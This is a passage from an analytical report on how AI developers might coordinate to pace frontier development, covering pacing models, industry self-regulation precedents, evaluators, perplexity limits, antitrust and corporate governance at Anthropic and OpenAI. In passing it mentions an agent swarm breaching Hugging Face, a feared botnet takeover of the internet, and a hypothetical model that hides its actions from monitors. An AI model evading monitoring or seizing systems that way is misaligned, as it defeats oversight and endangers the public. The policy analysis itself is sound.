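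Between the borders, pacing can last only if the lag before companies see what their rivals are doing is short enough. Suppose the discount rate is 3, as in the paper's example, and the hazard is a constant 0.8 whenever the frontier is above the threshold. The formula then gives a maximum lag of about 0.35, or four months if time is measured in years. If the hazard is 0.6, the maximum is about one month. Nobody has measured these quantities for real developers, but it makes sense that companies need to see what their rivals are doing sooner when they fear a disaster less.

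Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, and each stays slow because it knows the other would speed up if it sped up. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risk when they can see each other's capabilities, but their teams choose only once.

The model has only two firms, and safety improves at the same rate however much they spend on it, so the model can help explain delay but not safety budgets. It also assumes that firms ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they cared about that harm. The model suggests that real agreements are more likely to hold when all the companies fear the same danger, they can observe each other's progress, and cheating would bring a response that makes it unprofitable.

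### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Two older industries tried to police themselves after a disaster. US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that March. They feared that another accident at any plant would turn the public and regulators against all of them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

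The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams, which include staff from other nuclear companies, to inspect plants and grade them. The public doesn't see the grades, but the companies' chief executives do, so a company that does badly has to face its peers. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. INPO has the backing of a federal regulator that can close a plant. In 1987 the regulator shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO had already criticised the plant's managers repeatedly. It then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left soon afterwards.

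US nuclear plants became more reliable during the 1980s, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body. The government regulator tightened its rules in the same years, and every operator joined INPO, so there were no non-members for comparison.

The chemical industry offers a better test because many companies stayed out of its program. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the main US trade association launched Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. For the first decade or so, the association didn't require outside inspections or expel members that broke the codes.

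*Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with non-members between 1987 and 1996. It used the toxic emissions that US plants must report to the government, adjusted for size and industry. Companies that joined tended to pollute more than others in their industry. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates showed them improving more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from the reputation of membership without improving their practices.

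Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the study could not measure. The study also looked at pollution, which is only one kind of harm. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later found that Responsible Care plants had fewer accidents, so the program may have done more to reduce accidents, the danger that led to its creation, than to reduce pollution.

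Both industries had a shared fear, but the nuclear operators could also see one another's performance, and managers who neglected safety risked higher insurance premiums, embarrassment and their jobs. Responsible Care had little of this in the 1990s, which seems the best explanation for its weaker record on pollution. But most US electricity companies were regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so an operator that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival. AI developers are asking direct competitors for the same kind of restraint.

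### The September proposal

Amodei (2026) began *We Must Pace the Frontier* by trying to establish the shared fear. He argued that every developer should act as if OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face had been its own. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents might take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

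Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, but he did not propose halting training.

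Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither he nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Musk proposed a much weaker version. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would protect the public from some misuse, but rivals would take longer to see what a company has built, which makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain.

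The companies kept releasing new products. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists a new Claude model on 28 September and another on 7 October, the day OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface. These releases are weak evidence against the companies' sincerity, because a cheaper model or a better interface need not advance the frontier. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing is more awkward. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the filing states that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Lawyers write such filings cautiously, and Anthropic did announce a delay two months after the essay. Still, a rival deciding in October whether to slow down had good reason to take the filing more seriously than the essay.

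A conditional offer would fit Fudenberg and Koh's middle region better. An article in the legal publication Lawfare on coordinated pauses quotes one leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. If several companies mean this, they mainly lack a way to verify that the others have slowed down or paused.

### How far embedded evaluators have got

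Amodei regards evaluators embedded in AI companies as the key to verifying any promise about the pace of development, and Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion. When an evaluator can report on a company's internal progress, rivals learn sooner that the company is racing, so it gains less by racing in secret.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR had company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, although it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

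Other evaluators have less freedom. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier so far. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because the companies were worried about their trade secrets.

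METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter, after internal approval. The six evaluators at Anthropic are also kept separate from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. These precautions are sensible, but thezvi argues that both Anthropic and OpenAI now fall short of the employee-like access they promised.

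Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. But bank examiners work for an authority that can order changes, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that big banks also get whole teams of examiners, who draw on decades of established practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. His company sells security services, but his point is hard to dispute.

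The arrangement may not last, either. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's commitment as permanent, but Apollo Research's first stay at OpenAI is due to last four months. When AP asked the other big developers in October what they were doing about safety, Google cited its own testing and work on common norms. Meta mentioned updated standards and changes to its board's governance, and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, didn't respond.

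To check pacing, evaluators would also need different information, about computing power and training. This information is commercially sensitive, and it is what a rival would most want to know. Evaluators could confirm that a company had stayed within a limit without publishing the figures, much as an accountant can confirm that a company is solvent without publishing its contracts. But until the companies agree on a limit, evaluators can check each one only against its own promises.

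### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to define one on 22 November. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends that developers track how well their models predict text during pre-training. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity is

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to that number. A model that always narrows the choice to ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10. One that is always certain and always right has a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0, so lower is better.

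The table converts the published figures into more intuitive terms, assuming they use natural logarithms. The last column shows the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct next token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
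| OpenAI model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% |

These perplexities would be unusually low for ordinary prose, but code is easier to predict, and the test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own computer code, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Pachocki doesn't know what new capabilities will appear in the last range, and he does not propose it as the limit. He wants developers to choose a value together and promise not to exceed it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behavior. Developers would then set the next limit.

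This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold, except that it rises in steps. It could also shorten the lag, because a company can measure perplexity before it turns a model into a product. OpenAI put itself at some disadvantage by publishing its scores, which give competitors a clearer picture of its progress. That makes the proposal more credible than an essay alone would be.

The measure has a serious gap, which Pachocki acknowledges. It doesn't register improvements made after pre-training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of the company's progress in that period.

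Scores are also hard to compare across companies, because developers train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could use OpenAI's test only because it had access to the test data and used the same tokens. Nobody knows how predictable the test text is, so the lowest achievable score is also unknown. Near that lowest score, a small improvement could correspond to a large gain in capability.

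Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for limits and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Microsoft did, but Anthropic had not by the time thezvi wrote, perhaps because securities law restricts what a newly listed company can say before 14 December. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal does not settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. It also includes no penalty for a company that crosses the limit, so rivals would have to penalize that company by speeding up themselves.

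### The White House Accord

The broadest agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The executives were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Amodei, Meta's Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

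The text is only 308 words long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure the models don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
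- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that managers act on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The meetings could be useful, since Altman has suggested that they would suit a discussion of perplexity limits. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. A company can choose a lenient auditor, and the four layers don't require it to show the results to rivals or the public.

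The Accord carries no legal penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding". AP asked the White House how it would monitor compliance and got no direct answer. David Robinson, who had recently left a senior safety role at OpenAI, told AP that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law". Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, said the Accord lacked the specific testing and transparency guidelines included in the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden.

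In its favor, the Accord includes Meta and xAI, which had promised less than Anthropic and OpenAI, and it makes a board committee responsible for fixing problems. Critics could also quote the signed document against a company that ignored it. However, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." As in the early form of Responsible Care, members share principles but can't see who is following them. The Accord also doesn't limit their speed, as Gan's model shows.

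### Competition law and the charge of a cartel

Companies that wanted to agree on how fast to develop AI would face obstacles under competition law. US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal per se, whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

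Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust case may deter even joint testing and the sharing of safety information. Security offers some sign of this. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* complains that US companies aren't working together to stop distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. They all lose when outsiders copy their models, so one would expect them to cooperate. But they may have reasons besides antitrust not to, such as not wanting to reveal how much outsiders had copied.

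One response is to change or clarify the law. Another article in Lawfare proposes that Congress create a safe harbor for safety work, perhaps modeled on the exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats. Without new legislation, the Justice Department and the FTC could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Politics may make these changes harder, because the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, now also serves on Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which the president says will keep the United States dominant in AI.

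Companies could also choose a form of coordination that carries less legal risk. *Coordinated Pausing* compares four ways for developers to pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. They could respond individually to public pressure, agree to pause together, let a shared auditor decide when all must pause, or wait for the law to require it. Pausing under public pressure or by law requires no agreement between competitors, but public pressure isn't binding and legislation takes time.

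Critics who call pacing a cartel have a point that legal reform doesn't answer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company stays slow because it expects the other to retaliate if it speeds up, which is also why members of a price cartel keep prices high. But unlike a cartel's high prices, staying slow reduces the companies' profits in the model, leaving aside the disaster it averts.

Real developers are harder to judge because the model leaves out the cost of development. Training a new AI system is very expensive, so companies that agreed to train less could save money even if there were no danger. A regulator could reasonably ask them to prove that an agreement serves safety. Their case would be stronger if they limited only dangerous capabilities, published the terms, left prices and customers out of the agreement, let new companies join on the same terms, and ended the restriction once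 outside evaluators confirmed that the safety milestone had been met.

### Developers outside the agreement

The other obstacle is that companies outside an agreement can keep racing. If the members develop at half speed while an outsider eight months behind continues at full speed, the outsider catches up after 16 months. By then the members have made progress that would have taken eight months at full speed, so they have gained eight months for safety work. However much they slow down, the time they can gain before the outsider catches up equals their original lead.

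If Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind, an agreement among US companies can gain about that much time. Amodei hopes for one or two years. The shorter period might still be valuable, particularly if companies used it to improve their monitoring, but reaching two years would require companies outside the agreement to slow down as well.

One way to slow Chinese companies is to make it harder for them to catch up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants tighter restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and better protection against theft and unauthorised distillation. If Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, a slower US frontier would also give them less to copy, and the US lead would shrink more slowly than in the example. But Amodei's measures make a voluntary agreement with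 China less likely. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each country can certainly respond if the other speeds up. It is less clear that both governments fear the same disaster, or that either could see what the other's labs are doing. The incident hotline they agreed to set up in September may help with the first problem, since it lets them warn each other about accidents, but it doesn't reveal how fast either is moving.

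Open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for anyone to download, are easier to observe because outsiders can test the models without waiting for the company to grant access. But users can remove a model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights if the model proves dangerous.

An agreement among frontier AI companies doesn't have to slow them all at once. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the firm that is behind always races, which adds no danger because the leader's model sets the frontier. Restraint fails if the follower keeps racing after it catches up. So while the leading companies still had a lead to give up, they would need to persuade their closest followers, including Chinese and open-weight developers, to stop racing once they caught up.

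## Who controls the company: owners, boards and trusts

Managers at an AI developer usually make the first decision about whether to give up revenue to make a model safer, but the board of directors can dismiss them, and whoever elects the directors can replace the board. An ownership structure can therefore support safety spending by letting directors accept lower profits, protecting them from shareholders who object, or giving someone the power to remove directors who neglect safety.

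Permitting this spending is much easier than requiring it. At a low discount rate, the $100 million safety measure discussed earlier was worth its cost only if the company counted harm to outsiders as well as its own losses. A board allowed to count that harm can approve the measure, but it can also reject it unless someone has the power to hold the board to a duty. Protecting directors from removal by shareholders has a similar weakness, because it also leaves them free to spend too little on safety.

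### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its stock market listing, describes its public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

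The law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. Directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and don't choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. A board that read a risk report and delayed a model for a year would probably pass this test, as would a board that read the same report and released the model at once.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a private company, those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. In a listed company, they need 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing made it far easier to sue. The company was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price of $83, counting only shares already issued, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).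 At that price, a 2 percent stake was worth $22 billion, while the $2 million threshold could be met with about 24,100 shares.

A wealthy campaigner or a small pension fund could now sue over neglected safety, and an investor who thought Anthropic was spending too much on safety could also sue. People harmed by a model can't use this duty unless they own enough stock. Delaware's courts have rarely had to interpret the duty, so nobody can be confident of what a lawsuit would achieve.

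Directors of ordinary companies already have wide freedom to spend on safety if they can argue that it serves shareholders in the long run. Being a public benefit corporation matters most when that argument fails. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this form lets directors weigh public interests but doesn't make them directly accountable to the public.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

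Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to provide some of the missing accountability. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It holds one of the five kinds of share described in the registration statement of 26 October 2026.

| Share | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Class T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
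| Class F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| Class A | Public and other investors | One vote per share, or 49.9 percent together |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| Class N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote |

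Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* emphasises that nobody can outvote the founders. This is true of general shareholder votes, but the filing says their control doesn't cover the election of the trust's directors. The Tech Portal reports that the trust chooses four of the seven directors. The founders' votes decide the other three.

The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this in December 2023 in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* also finds no such power in the prospectus. To remove him, the trust would have to persuade the directors to act or replace them with others who would. The new directors would owe the same balancing duty as the rest of the board, so the trust couldn't simply give them orders.

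People have long doubted whether the trust could do even this against the owners' wishes. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* later made the thresholds public. As of late 2025, overriding the trust took either 85 percent of the voting stock or, together, 75 percent of the founders' voting shares, half of the preferred shares from the first major investment round, and 75 percent of the other voting preferred shares. Outside investors could therefore help override the trust, but they would have needed an unusual degree of agreement.

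The listing replaced that arrangement. The founders and employees can now overrule the trust if they act together, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026). The filing's front page says only that the trust "generally" has its power over directors, which leaves room for such an exception.

This protects the trust from investors who want faster returns, but it gives some of the power to override the trust to the people it is supposed to supervise. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, are two of the seven founders. Employees provide a safeguard because they could refuse to help the founders override the trust. But many employees also own shares and could lose money from a long delay.

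Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can cast its 50.1 percent. If three were left, two would be enough. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins. The company then cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment. Ending the two classes together makes sense if their main joint purpose is to check the trust. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the shares are gone.

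The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year. This would slow a hostile takeover. If the Class T share ever passed to someone outside the trust, Anthropic's rules would still require directors to follow the provisions on its public purpose.

### How the trust has used its power

So far the trust has used its power mainly to appoint people. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. Its appointees became a majority only in April 2026, according to a company statement quoted by Kingston, a business ethics professor, in an online discussion of the trust.

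Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, completed that majority. In its announcement, Anthropic pointed to his work on more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. This experience is relevant because drug companies routinely hold back valuable products until they have enough evidence of safety. He now sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and neither is a specialist in AI safety.

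Mowshowitz sees the trust as a body more for good governance than for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. In Anthropic's announcement that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had become a trustee, Shah praised his background in law, governance and international affairs. This experience could help trustees question managers, but the trustees may depend on those same managers to explain whether a model is dangerous.

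There is no known case of the trust removing a director, or of its appointees forcing a delay that managers opposed. The appointees may have influenced decisions in private, and outsiders would have no way to tell. This possibility makes the trust's record hard to judge, but it isn't evidence that the trust would win an open conflict.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warns shareholders in its registration statement that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which describes an earlier draft, reports that the company's decisions may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Investors who bought shares after such warnings would find it harder to claim that a safety delay had surprised them.

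But the warnings don't commit Anthropic to any delay. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to look more like a normal business. He believes its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also concludes that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other labs don't, but will slow down only if the industry does.

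Amodei went further on the day of the listing, 19 November. In a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Eleven days later he announced the delay to the next model's training. This is some evidence that the listing hadn't made Anthropic less willing to slow down, but it covers less than two weeks as a public company.

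Going public may also make safety claims easier to check. *The LLM Public Offering* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2026) notes that AI developers had funded their growth almost entirely from private sources, without the disclosure duties of a listed company. Anthropic must now report regularly on its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them about something important. A false statement about a specific safeguard would be riskier for the company than a promise to take "as long as is necessary", which is probably too vague to support much of a case.

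### Pressure without votes

Public investors can't vote Amodei out, but they can sell their shares. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports a first-day close of just over $97. A sharp fall in the price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to recruit people with stock. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day, but most existing holders must wait up to 180 days, and the founders up to a year.

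The founders' wealth is another source of pressure. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each founder, counting some options and stock awards, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge weakens their personal reason to put profit first but doesn't remove it, and a founder might also want a higher share price so that the charities receive more.

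Anthropic's contracts may matter more than any shareholder's opinion. By the end of September it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the quarter's loss to short-term purchases of computing capacity.

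Only $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is due within 12 months. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and later received about $79.4 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale of shares. Together, these sums would cover the first year's payments more than three times over, before other expenses. Anthropic could therefore fall a year behind and still make those payments, but it would then have less money for the larger ones that follow, and perhaps fewer customers.

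Some of Anthropic's investors also profit from its spending on computing. The chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC took part in the private sale, as did Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. They need votes less than ordinary shareholders do, because Anthropic depends on them for chips and data centres.

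### OpenAI's board in 2023

A board can lose control of a company while keeping its legal powers, as happened at OpenAI in 2023. A nonprofit controlled the company at the time, and investors had no vote on its board. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

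The OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in 2023, and his return days later, is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the board acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because it was worried about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also explained their decision poorly, so employees had little reason to side with them. A board that had published evidence of a dangerous model might have kept more support.

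The episode shows that the power to dismiss a chief executive means little if the staff will follow him elsewhere. The employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion for OpenAI. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had advised OpenAI and spoken with Anthropic about its trust, told TheWrap that something similar could happen at Anthropic.

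### OpenAI after the recapitalisation

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent. Employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the Group's directors, so it can control the board without a majority of the shares.

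The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, set conditions before letting the change go ahead. One is that the Group's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. Anthropic's directors have no equivalent rule and must balance the company's mission against shareholders' financial interests even when a model is dangerous. On paper, OpenAI's directors therefore come closer to having a duty to put safety first.

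The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards or stop a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends meetings of the Group's board but isn't a member. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, were not on the Group's board. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before major changes to its governance.

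These rules leave room for conflicts of interest. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the Group's board when the new structure began, so to overrule that board they would have to reverse their own decisions. The Foundation's wealth is largely OpenAI stock, and a year's delay could reduce what it has to give away. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, has no economic rights in its share.

Unlike Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's structure has enforcers outside the company, the attorneys general. But they have many other duties and may not know that a dispute over a model is under way. They could also agree to relax the conditions. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who expects OpenAI to ask for this if its structure makes it hard to list its shares at a good price. That is a prediction, but OpenAI has changed its structure before to attract capital.

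### Companies with a controlling owner

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no comparable safety body with power over their owners. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of the votes. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but the talks failed in 2021. Its safety budget depends on Alphabet, though Alphabet's advertising profits make a costly delay easier to afford. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes. According to The Straits Times, Meta resisted activist shareholders on children's safety for years before agreeing in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by 2024, and it is now part of SpaceX, which Musk controls. Controlling owners can fund safety or cut its budget without persuading anyone else.

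### A delay that costs a year's lead

Suppose a company finds that its best new model sometimes hides its actions from the monitors. It could release the model now with extra filters, or spend a year retraining it while a rival catches up. The table shows who would have the power to delay the release.

| Company | Who decides | Who can overrule them | Evidence that anyone has used this power |
|---|---|---|---|
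| Anthropic | Amodei and the board | The trust, by replacing directors, although founders and employees may be able to overrule it | The trust has appointed directors, but there is no known removal or forced delay |
| OpenAI | Altman and the Group's board | The Foundation, by replacing directors, or its safety committee, by stopping the release | The old board dismissed Altman, who returned within five days. The committee is not known to have stopped a release against managers' wishes |
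| Google DeepMind | Its managers and Alphabet | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can largely determine | No known case of this size |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody without his votes, outside the courts and regulators | Meta's delay of a Muse model |
| xAI | Musk | Nobody without his votes, outside the courts and regulators | No known case of this size |

Anthropic's structure would probably protect Amodei if he wanted to wait. Ordinary shareholders couldn't remove him, and the company's public benefit form would make a lawsuit over lost profits hard to win. The recent six-week delay is consistent with this, since Amodei presented it as the company's own choice. A year's delay would be much harder to sustain, because payments on contracts for computing power would keep falling due.

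If he wanted to release the model, the trust would have to learn of the danger before it could object. It might then need to replace several directors, and the new ones would have to study the evidence before overruling or dismissing him. Meanwhile, the founders could ask employees to help them override the trust. Anthropic could release the model before the dispute ended, unless the board agreed to hold it back until then.

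OpenAI's safety committee could act faster because it can stop a release directly. But stopping a release wouldn't necessarily prevent the company from using the model internally, where the model could still hide its actions from the monitors. And if Altman fought the decision, the committee would need enough support from employees to avoid a repeat of 2023, when the board fired him and he returned within days after most employees threatened to leave.

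## Staff and safety culture

OpenAI's staff forced their own board to back down in 2023, so they could presumably also make it hard for managers to cut safety work. Whether they would try depends on safety culture, the shared habits that decide whether staff raise hazards and whether managers act on them. Any company can claim a good culture, but four parts of it can, at least in principle, be observed:

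- **Who can stop a launch or a training run.** It also matters who has to prove their case. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms puts the burden on those who want to continue.
- **Whether bad news reaches people who can act on it.** At OpenAI, news of the agents' messages didn't reach the people who repaired Artifactory.
- **What gets people promoted.** Outsiders know almost nothing about this at AI companies.
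- **Whether safety staff have their own budget and reporting line.** OpenAI's Superalignment team had no compute budget of its own.

### NASA before Columbia

NASA had serious weaknesses in most of these areas even after a disaster led it to reform. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people, after a contractor's engineers had argued against launching in the cold. NASA created an independent safety office, as a presidential commission had told it to, and its next 87 shuttle missions all returned safely. In January 2003, insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people.

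The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003) concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Fuel tanks had shed foam on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to see foam loss as a maintenance problem. When a large piece hit a booster on another shuttle in October 2002, they asked for an analysis but let the deadline slip until after Columbia's planned landing.

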